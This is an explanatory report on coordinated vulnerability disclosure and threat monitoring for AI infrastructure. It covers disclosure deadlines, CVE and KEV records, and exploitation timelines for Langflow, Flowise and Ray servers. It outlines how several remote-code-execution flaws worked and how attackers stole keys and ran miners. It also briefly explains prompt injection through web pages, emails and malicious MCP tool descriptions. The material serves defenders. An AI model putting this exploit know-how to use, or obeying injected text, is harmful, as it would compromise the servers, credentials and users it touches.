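# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and threat monitoring for AI infrastructure and agent protocols

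## How vulnerability disclosure and threat monitoring work

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once a fix is available or a deadline passes. Threat monitoring means watching for exposed systems and attacks by scanning the internet, running decoy machines and checking logs. Both practices began with ordinary software such as operating systems, browsers and routers. In the past few years, companies have added a layer of software that runs AI models and connects them to data, tools and one another. Many flaws in that layer are the kinds of programming errors that security teams have handled for decades. Others come from a protocol's specification or from how a model responds to text, and the older procedures suit these less well.

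CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long mediated between the people who find vulnerabilities and the people who must fix them. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a process for reducing an attacker's advantage while a vulnerability is being fixed. Participants must repeatedly decide what to do with the information they have, who else needs it, and when.

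### One flaw, from report to update

Quayside is an invented example of a free, open-source model server, a program that loads an AI model onto a machine and answers requests over a network. A researcher reading its code notices that the function for loading a new model never checks whether the caller has logged in. Some model file formats can carry executable code along with the model's numbers, so a stranger who can reach the server could make it fetch a doctored file and run the code inside. Running commands on someone else's machine over a network is called remote code execution, and flaws that allow it are among the most serious.

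The researcher, known as the finder, confirms the flaw on a copy of Quayside on her own computer, which matters legally as well as ethically. On 3 March she reports it to the project. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, asks finders to contact the project that maintains the software, and many projects have a security mailbox or private form for such reports. Her report gives the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the problem and what an attacker would gain. She keeps it out of the public bug tracker because attackers read public trackers too.

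Quayside's maintainers are the vendor, a term that in this field includes volunteers who don't sell software. LF Networking's *LFN Vulnerability Reporting* illustrates what a well-run project offers a reporter: an acknowledgement within a few business days, a private ticket, an agreed publication date, and credit in the published notice unless the reporter prefers to stay anonymous. The maintainers then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, deciding whether it is real, and ranking it against their other pending work. If they never answered, the researcher could turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a third party that helps finder and vendor agree on fixes and dates. Coordinators also step in when several vendors must fix the same flaw, which is called multi-party disclosure.

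While the maintainers work on a fix, the few people who know about the flaw keep it secret, which is called an embargo. CERT/CC's guide warns that an embargo is more likely to leak as more parties are involved and the wait gets longer. Open-source projects have a further difficulty because anyone can watch their code change. The careful approach is to write the patch in a private copy of the code, then release the patch, the new version and the explanation together.

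Quayside does so on 20 April, 48 days after the report. The explanation is the advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions, the severity of the flaw, the version that fixes it, and interim measures for users who can't update. It includes a CVE identifier, a public number assigned to a single vulnerability so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously.

Once the advisory is out, the companies that run Quayside (CERT/CC calls them deployers) have to learn of it, find their own copies of the software, test the new version and install it. Attackers start looking for the flaw on the same day, and they can find the missing login check by comparing the old code with the new.

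### Where the 90 days came from

Those steps don't include a deadline. CERT/CC (2000) set an early one, telling the Bugtraq mailing list that from 9 October it would publish reported flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could change the date if a flaw was being actively exploited or an established standard needed to change. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same terms.

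The better-known 90-day deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took over six months and some never came. The team called that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a term that now commonly covers disclosure with deadlines too. The new rule quickly caused friction. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the team, then six months old, published a Microsoft flaw on 11 January 2015 before the company had patched it, and did the same to Apple less than two weeks later.

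A month later, Google (2015) applied the 90-day deadline to all its researchers and added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. It called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice, compared with 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers. It chose the number based on what it judged vendors could manage at the time.

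By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of Project Zero's reports. That is a good record, but it slightly overstates how well the industry handles reports in general. These were expert reports from Google, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritized them over other people's reports that had no deadline. A volunteer project with two maintainers may not be able to fix vulnerabilities as quickly.

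From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero also held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. Under its new policy, described in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), it publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of whether or when the vendor fixes it. It will cut this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three days after Project Zero announced this policy, Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027.

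The invented case shows how much the choice of policy matters. The finder reported on 3 March and the fix arrived on 20 April.

| Policy applied to the Quayside flaw | Publication date |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC: 45 days from the report | 17 April, before the fix, unless the parties agree another date |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026: 30 days after a timely fix | 20 May |
| Project Zero, current: 90 days from the report | 1 June |
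| Project Zero, from February 2027: 60 days | 2 May |
| Project Zero, from January 2028: 30 days | 2 April, before the fix |
| Anthropic, from January 2027: 30 days for a critical flaw | 2 April, before the fix, or 16 April with an extension |

If a vendor took a respectable seven weeks to patch a flaw, the strictest of these rules would allow the flaw to be published while every user was still exposed. The policies also differ on what should happen after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 30-day pause between the patch and the release of full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich considers such pauses meaningless now that attackers can reconstruct a flaw from its patch almost immediately. If she is right, the pause delays only less capable attackers, though that may still be useful.

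### What a finder gains and risks

The finder of the Quayside vulnerability is named in the advisory and gets a CVE identifier she can cite. She might also get money if the project runs a bug bounty (a scheme that pays for valid reports), but many open-source projects don't.

The researcher's risks are mostly legal. Laws against unauthorised access, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act, can apply even to a researcher who meant no harm, as can the ban on breaking digital locks in section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Both laws are still changing. In September 2026, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported a live reform clause for the British act and four renewals under the American one. Contracts can also bind researchers, and CERT/CC advises finders to consider the implications of any non-disclosure agreement before they report.

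Safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects a finder who acts in good faith and stays within stated limits. The Linux Foundation's *Strengthening Security* gives a modest example, in which the foundation promises not to sue anyone simply for reporting a vulnerability but says it cannot promise what others will do. If the researcher had tested the flaw on a company's live Quayside server, a promise from Quayside's maintainers would not have protected the researcher against that company.

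Statutory protections for good-faith reporters exist but can be narrow. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* describes a 2016 French law that protects them only if they report to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and to nobody else, so it doesn't cover a finder who also tells the vendor. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires manufacturers of digital products to have a CVD policy, with full compliance due in December 2027.

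### What the public records tell a defender

A CVE record contains an identifier, a short description, the affected product and versions, and references. CVE numbering authorities (CNAs) can issue identifiers, each within a defined scope. For example, a large vendor covers its own products, and GitHub can issue identifiers for open-source projects hosted on its platform. CERT/CC assigns an identifier when no affected vendor is a CNA, when a vendor that is a CNA declines to, or when it is unclear which CNA is responsible in a case involving several vendors. The CVE programme nearly lost its US government funding in 2025 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for better records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

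CVE records go into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. NIST used to analyse every record and add a severity score and a structured list of affected products. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would do this only for priority cases. The Hacker News (2026) lists these as flaws already known to be under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that counts as critical under a 2021 executive order. Other flaws still get an entry, but without NIST's additions. A new AI tool can easily fall outside the priority categories, and a company whose scanner relies on NVD product lists may then never learn of a flaw in it.

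GitHub's advisory database partly fills the gap. It links each flaw to a package and a range of versions, and it can automatically alert projects that declare a dependency on that package. This suits AI software, much of which developers install as Python or JavaScript packages. It does little for someone who deployed a ready-made Quayside image on a server and no longer maintains it.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating severity from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, still in wide use, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a numerical weight. The Quayside attack works over a network (0.85), takes no special conditions (0.77), and needs neither a login (0.85) nor any action by a user (0.85). Multiplying these four weights together and by a constant of 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 3.89. Total loss of confidentiality, integrity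 and availability gives an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The sum, rounded up to one decimal, is 9.8, which counts as critical. If the attacker had needed an administrator's login, the score would be 7.2. This base score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether a given company's server is reachable.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses the first of those gaps. It is a statistical model, updated daily, that estimates the probability that anyone anywhere will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses signals such as the type of flaw, whether public attack code exists, and past attacks. The model has little data on the day an advisory is published, so a low estimate then offers little reassurance.

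CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE identifier and there is reliable evidence of its use in attacks. A flaw without an identifier cannot appear, however often attackers use it. The listing date does not show when attacks began. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, includes a caution that its dates mark the first listing in a catalogue.

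These distinctions matter more as the number of published vulnerabilities grows. Counts differ slightly, but *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another tally. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4%. Zero Day Clock declines to calculate this share because more organisations may now issue identifiers, which increases the number of records without any change in attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco's Talos unit found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year and a 37% rise in additions to KEV. No team can treat every high score as an emergency, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues for also weighing exploitation data, exposure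 and business impact. On 20 April the Quayside flaw would have a severity score of 9.8, no KEV entry and probably a low EPSS forecast, but a company with Quayside open to the internet should still patch it that afternoon.

### Three ways of watching

Internet scanning services such as Shodan and Censys find exposed servers by sending connection requests to vast numbers of addresses and recording the responses, which often include the product's name and version. After the Quayside advisory, a scan could show how many servers are reachable, and a repeat scan weeks later could show how many still run the old version. Scans miss everything behind a firewall and cannot reliably distinguish a neglected production machine from a student's experiment or a decoy. They also don't show how many of the exposed servers attackers have entered.

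Honeypots are decoy systems that record what attackers do. Zero Day Clock charts observations from the honeypots of the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity online. In the first week of September 2026, these included attempts to exploit flaws from 2017 and 2018 in the PHPUnit testing tool and Fortinet's firewall software. Attackers evidently still find old flaws useful. But honeypots mainly attract indiscriminate attackers, since an intruder targeting a particular company has no reason to touch one. A decoy that imitates a web server also won't record attacks on an AI agent.

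Only an organisation's own logs can show whether an attack on it succeeded. Useful logs for Quayside would cover requests to load a model, programs the server started, and connections it opened to unfamiliar addresses. Logs contain only what someone chose to record, intruders may erase them, and companies seldom share them. Logs of AI agents are also harder to interpret, because an agent that an attacker has misled uses its own valid credentials, so its entries can look like ordinary work.

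Monitoring affects disclosure because evidence of attacks shortens the timetable. Google and Anthropic both aim for seven days once someone is exploiting a flaw.

### The AI software in question

AI infrastructure is the software and servers that run models and connect them to data and tools. The lowest layer covered here is model servers, such as Ollama, which lets people run models on their own machines. These servers have access to expensive processors and sometimes to private prompts, but developers often start them as experiments, without the protections a company would put around a database.

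Workflow builders such as Langflow sit above them. A user connects components on a screen, such as a model, a document store or custom code, and the builder runs the result. The builder stores passwords and access keys for the services it connects, and it may run users' code by design, so a missing login check is dangerous.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Since instructions and data reach the model in the same form, an attacker can place text in its input, such as in a web page or an email, that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This is called prompt injection.

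The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol that connects an AI application to tools and data sources. The application contains an MCP client, and each tool or data source sits behind an MCP server. The client requests a list of the server's tools, with their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The application passes this list to the model, which picks a tool. The client then sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result for the model to read. A server may be remote and reached over the web, or local, in which case the application starts it as a program on the user's computer. Internet scans never find local servers. Because the model reads the tool descriptions, a malicious server can attempt prompt injection before anyone has used a tool.

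Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is an open protocol that agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. Another agent reads the card, logs in if required and sends a request. The receiving agent can open a task, report progress, ask for more information and return a result without revealing which model or tools it uses. For example, an AI travel agent might hand a hotel booking to another company's agent, which might use MCP to query its reservation database.

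Developers usually implement either protocol with a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library. An error in an SDK spreads to the products built on it. A flaw in the specification, the protocol's written rules, spreads further because every implementation that follows the rules correctly will contain it.

### Four assumptions

The Quayside story went smoothly because it met four conditions, and CVD depends on all of them.

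In traditional software disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to an identifiable vendor. With AI systems, this first step can fail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which channels were available. Some had found flaws that involved several developers and asked where to report them. The usual answer was to report them to several places, each with its own form.

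Quayside's maintainers could also fix the flaw in a new numbered version, which added a login check. A model's readiness to follow planted instructions can't be fixed by changing a comparable line of code, and a flaw in a specification may require a new version of the specification before anyone can repair an SDK. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow extra time for changes to standards. If a vendor denies that there is anything to fix, Project Zero publishes the bug, reasoning that a bug that isn't a security problem doesn't need to be kept secret.

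Users must also be able to update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, noted that a flaw is fixed for end users only when they have downloaded and installed the update. Someone has to know that the server exists and have the authority to restart it, and products several suppliers down the chain may contain the same code.

The last assumption is that the finder learns of a vulnerability before attackers do. An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the vulnerability. Anthropic says this assumption is failing because a bug that one model can find is increasingly found by other models too, and gives this as a reason for its shorter deadlines. Attackers can also catch up on the day the advisory is published. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attacks begin as soon as a patch is released.

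## Langflow: attacks within hours of disclosure

Langflow is a free, open-source workflow builder. Users can rewrite the Python code behind each component they place on the screen, and the Langflow server runs that code without a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what code can touch). Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Anyone with an ordinary account can run their own code on the server, which would count as a critical flaw in most products.

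The login is therefore almost the only barrier between a stranger and the server. Sunkavally, of the security firm Horizon3, doubted several earlier Langflow CVEs because they seemed to assume that the attacker already had a password or that the server's login was turned off. Langflow servers are worth breaking into because they store access keys, often for model providers, cloud accounts and databases.

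### Two flaws, two timelines

Horizon3 found a vulnerability in Langflow, later designated CVE-2025-3248, that let attackers run commands without an account. Langflow has a function that checks whether a user's code is valid, and in early versions anyone could call it. The function read in the definitions in the submitted code without calling them, but Python evaluates some parts of a definition, such as the default values of a function's arguments, as soon as it reads them. A command placed there would run during the check.

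CVE-2026-33017, a year later, was in a feature designed to work without a login. Langflow users can make a flow public, for instance as a chatbot on a website, so that visitors can run it. The server also accepted a replacement definition of the flow from the visitor, which could include new Python code. Adding a login check would have broken the feature, so the advisory recommended that the server ignore any definition a visitor sends and run only the stored one.

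| Event | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the project | 22 February 2025 | Not given in the advisory |
| Advisory | 7 April 2025 (CVE record) | 16 March 2026 in Langflow's repository, 17 March in GitHub's database |
| CVE record | 7 April 2025 | 20 March 2026 |
| Working exploit public | 9 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 at the latest, in the advisory |
| First attack | By 5 May 2025 | 18 March 2026 (first seen) |
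| KEV listing | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Release with a working fix | 31 March 2025 (1.3.0) | 14 April 2026 (1.9.0) |

Horizon3 struggled at first to get an answer in 2025. It filed a private report on GitHub, then a public note asking the maintainers to read that report, then a report through the HackerOne account of DataStax, a company that backed Langflow. It received an acknowledgement on 26 February, after emailing DataStax. On 5 March, the maintainers merged a fix that required users to log in before using the code-checking function. HackerOne triaged its copy of the report 12 days later.

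The fix was released 37 days after the report, within the 45 days that CERT/CC allows. For the last 26 of those days, the fix was in Langflow's public code, where attackers could study it, but users had no new version to install. Getting a CVE identifier was also slow. Horizon3 asked MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, for one on 10 March and had not received one by 2 April. It then asked the security firm VulnCheck, which assigned one the next day.

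Horizon3 published its full account on 9 April because someone else had published an exploit that day. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 5 May, so attacks had begun by then. They have continued since. Intruder's tracker page, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), includes social media posts from November 2026 about an attempt to steal AI keys from a VulnCheck decoy through the same flaw.

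### Twenty hours in March 2026

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on the company's Langflow honeypots came just under 20 hours after the advisory was published, the best-known figure about Langflow. GitHub's database published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up honeypots running vulnerable copies of Langflow with several cloud providers, and the first attack reached one at 16:04 the next day.

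Over 48 hours Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses. Four of them sent an identical test command that reported back to the sender if it worked, and Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind all four. The requests had features typical of Nuclei, a widely used open-source scanner, but its public library had no template for this flaw, so someone had apparently written one privately. The other two addresses used custom scripts. One looked through the server's files and tried to download a second program. The other copied the server's environment variables, where Langflow installations usually keep their passwords and keys, and then searched for databases and configuration files. That theft began about 25 hours after the advisory appeared. Both addresses sent their findings to the same server, so one operator may have controlled both.

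Sysdig reported in a headline that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours". These pipelines were Sysdig's decoys, so the evidence shows what attackers attempted and how quickly, but not how many real companies they broke into.

The 20-hour figure also depends on the starting point. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives 16 March as the date the advisory appeared in Langflow's own repository, a day before the database entry that Sysdig used. The interval from that advisory to the first observed attack is somewhere between 40 and 64 hours. Attacks may also have begun earlier than Sysdig observed, because it put its honeypots online only after the database entry. It is safer to say that attacks began within about two days of the first publication and within a day of the flaw's wider circulation.

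Sysdig's statement that attackers had no public exploit code needs more correction. No separate code repository for the flaw existed on GitHub at the time. But the copy of the advisory in OSV's open database of flaws in open-source packages, *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), contains a complete working attack and a log of successful tests. OSV last changed that copy 11 minutes after the advisory reached GitHub's database. The attackers needed to adapt this attack for scanning, which is much less work than deriving an exploit from a description.

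Meanwhile, defenders had no patched version to install, and GitHub's entry listed the patched versions as "None". The CVE record, which many companies' scanners depend on, appeared on 20 March, more than a day after the first attack, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Public sources then began to name version 1.8.2 as the fix. Engelberg and Ouzan tested that version for the software company JFrog on 26 March and found that the attack still worked on both the Python package and the official ready-made image (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). They told the maintainers, who corrected the advisory. An administrator who had promptly updated to 1.8.2 would have remained exposed, probably without knowing it.

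CISA had listed the flaw the day before, a week after Sysdig saw the first attack. A copy of the KEV entry, *Langflow Code Injection Vulnerability*, gives 8 April as the deadline for action, but version 1.9.0 came out six days later, on 14 April. Anyone bound by the deadline had to find some other protection or follow the entry's last resort and stop using Langflow.

### The automatic login

The 2025 fix had relied on users having to log in, but a default installation did not ask for a password. Langflow's automatic login setting, which was on by default until October 2026, signs in every visitor as a superuser, an account with full control. The setting is convenient on a developer's own laptop, and a comment in the code warns against using it anywhere else. Sunkavally believed that most servers exposed to the internet had it turned off.

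On 2 July 2026, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on CVE-2026-9103 reported that the automatic login gave anyone who could reach the server a superuser access token valid for 365 days. A second IBM *Security Bulletin* (2026), issued the same day, reported that an attacker could use such a token to access the code-checking function that the maintainers had put behind the login in 2025. IBM gave this combination its own identifier, CVE-2026-9198, and released version 1.10.1 to fix both problems. CISA added the combined flaw to KEV in August.

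Disabling automatic login did not always secure a server. Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* explains that versions up to 1.10.1 created a superuser account with a standard password. Langflow was supposed to delete the account when an operator disabled automatic login, but kept it if anyone had already used it.

On 28 October, IBM issued a bulletin on four flaws in every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Attackers could exploit two of them without an account, and both scored 9.8 for severity. CVE-2026-93680 let attackers bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run code. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM describing one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control".

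*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) connects that phrase to CVE-2026-93680 and explains that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the superuser token, but the server still issued one to anybody who asked. IBM's quoted wording does not identify the earlier fix, but it is probably the July repair of CVE-2026-9103, since the token's long life was part of that complaint. A shorter life limits the damage from a stolen token, but it does not stop an attacker who can use a token immediately and then request another.

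The second critical flaw involved MCP, through which Langflow can offer its flows as tools to other AI applications. IBM says that an attacker could reach it through the step in which a client asks for the list of tools. In Trent's reconstruction, an attacker with the free superuser session finds tools for creating and running flows, builds a flow that contains a Python component, and has the server run it. Every step after the first uses Langflow as intended. (OX Security's April 2026 report on MCP flaws had also covered Langflow.)

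Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8, released the same day, still had all four flaws, so cautious administrators who chose the smaller update gained no protection from them. Upgrading to 1.13.0 could lock out users who had never set a password, and it removed several components, according to Langflow's release notes. IBM offered no temporary measure for people who needed time to test. It also published records for 29 other Langflow flaws on 29 October. A further flaw followed on 3 December and affected 1.13.0 itself, though Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) notes that an attacker needs an account to exploit it.

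### Hours or months

Flowise, another open-source tool for building AI workflows, had a vulnerability, CVE-2025-59528, that was rated at least as severe, with a score of 10.0. One Flowise component lets users enter settings for connecting to an MCP server. Flowise ran that text as JavaScript, so an attacker could enter commands instead. According to Flowise's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, the attacker needed only an API token, which programs use in place of a password.

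Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database, CISA had noted by 22 September that demonstration exploit code existed. VulnCheck's decoys first recorded an attack on 6 April 2026, according to a report reposted on longform.social. That was 196 days after CISA's note. SecurityWeek reports that VulnCheck said the flaw had by then been public for more than six months.

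These are the intervals that the public record supports for the two products:

| Flaw | Clock starts | Attack evidence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow CVE-2026-33017 | Entry in GitHub's database | First attack on Sysdig's honeypots | 20 hours |
| Langflow CVE-2025-3248 | CVE record | KEV listing | 28 days at most |
| Langflow CVE-2026-9198 | IBM's bulletin | KEV listing | 33 days at most |
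| Langflow CVE-2026-33497 | Public scanner template | First attack seen by CrowdSec | 37 days |
| Flowise CVE-2025-59528 | CISA's note of exploit code | First attack on VulnCheck's decoys | 196 days |

The fourth row comes from CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). CrowdSec, which gathers attack reports from its users' servers, had been looking for attempts on that flaw for 16 days before it saw one, so the delay was not simply a gap in its monitoring. The Flowise figure is less certain because it is based on the first attack VulnCheck saw, and SonicWall, a firewall maker, also reports attacks on the flaw in an undated notice.

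Five flaws are too few to show how quickly attacks typically begin. The Flowise case suggests that published exploit code does not always lead to attacks within hours, since attackers had such code and apparently did not use it for half a year. They may have exploited the Langflow flaw of March 2026 faster because it needed no token and had no patch. The shortest interval matters most to defenders, because nobody can tell on the day of an advisory how soon attacks will follow. Flowise's users had months to update. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that VulnCheck still counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet on the day attacks were first seen, but that count does not separate patched servers from unpatched ones.

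### Who gained from the published details

The monitoring worked well in March 2026. Sysdig had evidence of attacks within a day, and CISA acted on the flaw within a week. KEV was less complete later in the year. CrowdSec saw attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33497 from 275 addresses in the second half of August, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September. CISA added no Langflow flaw to KEV between 4 August and 30 October. A company that patched only what KEV listed would have missed CVE-2026-33497, which exposes the secret key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. A stolen key still works after an update, so the operator has to replace the key as well.

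The repair was the weakest part of the system. An embargo and a well-written advisory are of limited use if the new version is still vulnerable, and the first supposed fix for CVE-2026-33017 did not work. In July, IBM (2026) disclosed that the same public-flow feature still let strangers run code because the server checked flows against an incomplete list of forbidden components.

On balance, the details published in March 2026 helped attackers more than defenders. The advisory made a tested attack public four weeks before a working fix existed. To block access to the vulnerable feature or disable public flows, as Sysdig advised, defenders needed only the feature's name and a short explanation. Engelberg and Ouzan needed a working exploit to discover that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, but the maintainers could have shared one with testers privately.

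Leaving out the exploit might not have gained much time. In 2025 an outsider published an exploit two days after the CVE record appeared, using a different Python feature from the one Horizon3 had used. But that outsider had a public patch to study. In March 2026 there was no working patch, and even a few days' delay would have helped.

IBM's October bulletin, by contrast, said very little. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, found no reports of attacks by 3 November, but by then Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing and attacking systems, had a module that used the login bypass to list a server's tools. The bulletin also didn't say whether a server with automatic login turned off was vulnerable, which an operator unable to update that week would have wanted to know.

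## Ray and Ollama: AI servers left open to the internet

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, rejected a vulnerability report, whereas Langflow's maintainers accepted the reports they received, even when their fixes fell short. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model or serving it to users, across a cluster of machines. A developer submits a job through Ray's dashboard or its Jobs API, the interface that other programs use, and the cluster runs it. A job can be any command, and Ray had no login until November 2025, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster.

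In late 2023, the security firms Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth, the missing login on the Jobs API, became CVE-2023-48022 and has a severity score of 9.8.

### A disputed flaw

Anyscale called the missing login a design decision. According to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVEs*, a summary of the company's statement, Anyscale placed Ray's security boundary outside the cluster and so considered the open API neither a vulnerability nor even a bug. Ray's *Security* page gives the reasoning. Ray exists to run whatever code it receives, and it can't distinguish "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". Whoever runs Ray must therefore keep strangers away from it with firewalls and private networks. A login would be a useful second line of defence, and Anyscale planned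 to add one later. (Anthropic has taken a similar "by design" position on command execution in MCP's SDKs.)

This argument is reasonable but limited. The Jobs API worked as documented, and an operator who followed the documentation was not exposed to the internet. But without agreement that there was a flaw, the disclosure process had no patch to prepare and no safe version to recommend.

Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, replied in March 2024 with *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. It argued that people did not deploy Ray the way Anyscale assumed. Many ready-made configurations on GitHub opened the dashboard on every network the machine was connected to. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also encouraged users to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had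 not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE. The two companies agreed on how Ray behaved, but not on whether Anyscale should protect users who had not read the documentation.

### ShadowRay

Oligo also had evidence of attacks, which it named ShadowRay and described as the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. Ray keeps a history of past jobs, so the researchers could read intruders' commands on the open dashboards. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which let an attacker run commands remotely. The intruders could also access passwords for production databases, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack.

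The first miner Oligo found dated from 21 February 2024. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques and campaigns, gives September 2023 as the campaign's start, but the evidence for that date is weaker. Public scan records showed that an address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September, and Oligo concluded only that the breach might have begun before the CVE record appeared on 28 November.

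The number of compromised Ray servers is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in its headline but hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, in its text. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March. These figures may be compatible, because a scan may detect only one dashboard for a whole cluster that an intruder controls.

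Because there was no patch to wait for, Oligo contacted affected companies itself and reported the exposed OpenAI tokens through OpenAI's bug bounty. Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. The company noted in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that clusters on its own hosted service already had authentication enabled.

### What the "disputed" label did

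The CVE programme can mark a record as disputed without deciding who is right. Oligo found that many scanners ignored records with this label, and that OSV's database did not contain the Ray flaw. A company could scan its systems, get a clean result and still have a cluster that anyone could use. Oligo had a commercial reason to stress this, since its product looks for attacks rather than listed flaws. Still, the check in Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), written for the company's Nessus scanner, dates from 19 April 2024, 143 days after the CVE record and only a few weeks after Oligo's report.

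OSV now has an entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), but it still marks the flaw as disputed and lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. Ray kept the same open API for almost two years after version 2.8.0, so a scanner that compares version numbers with this list would not flag version 2.51. Operators therefore have to test whether the dashboard responds to unauthenticated requests.

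*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second campaign against Ray servers, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent servers a small job that made any server that ran it contact an address they were watching. They then used Ray's scheduling to start their software on every machine in a cluster. To avoid notice, they used only about 60% of the processors. They also shut down rival groups' miners. Comments in the code suggested that a language model had written some of it. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were distributing the software through GitHub. When that repository came down a week later, they opened another the same day.

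Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", which is close to Anyscale's own account. They also report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The 230,000 figure comes from Shodan and includes honeypots, and they don't say how many of the servers would run a stranger's job. In one of the post's chart captions, they describe the growth as tenfold, which would imply a starting point of around 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

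### Ray gets a login

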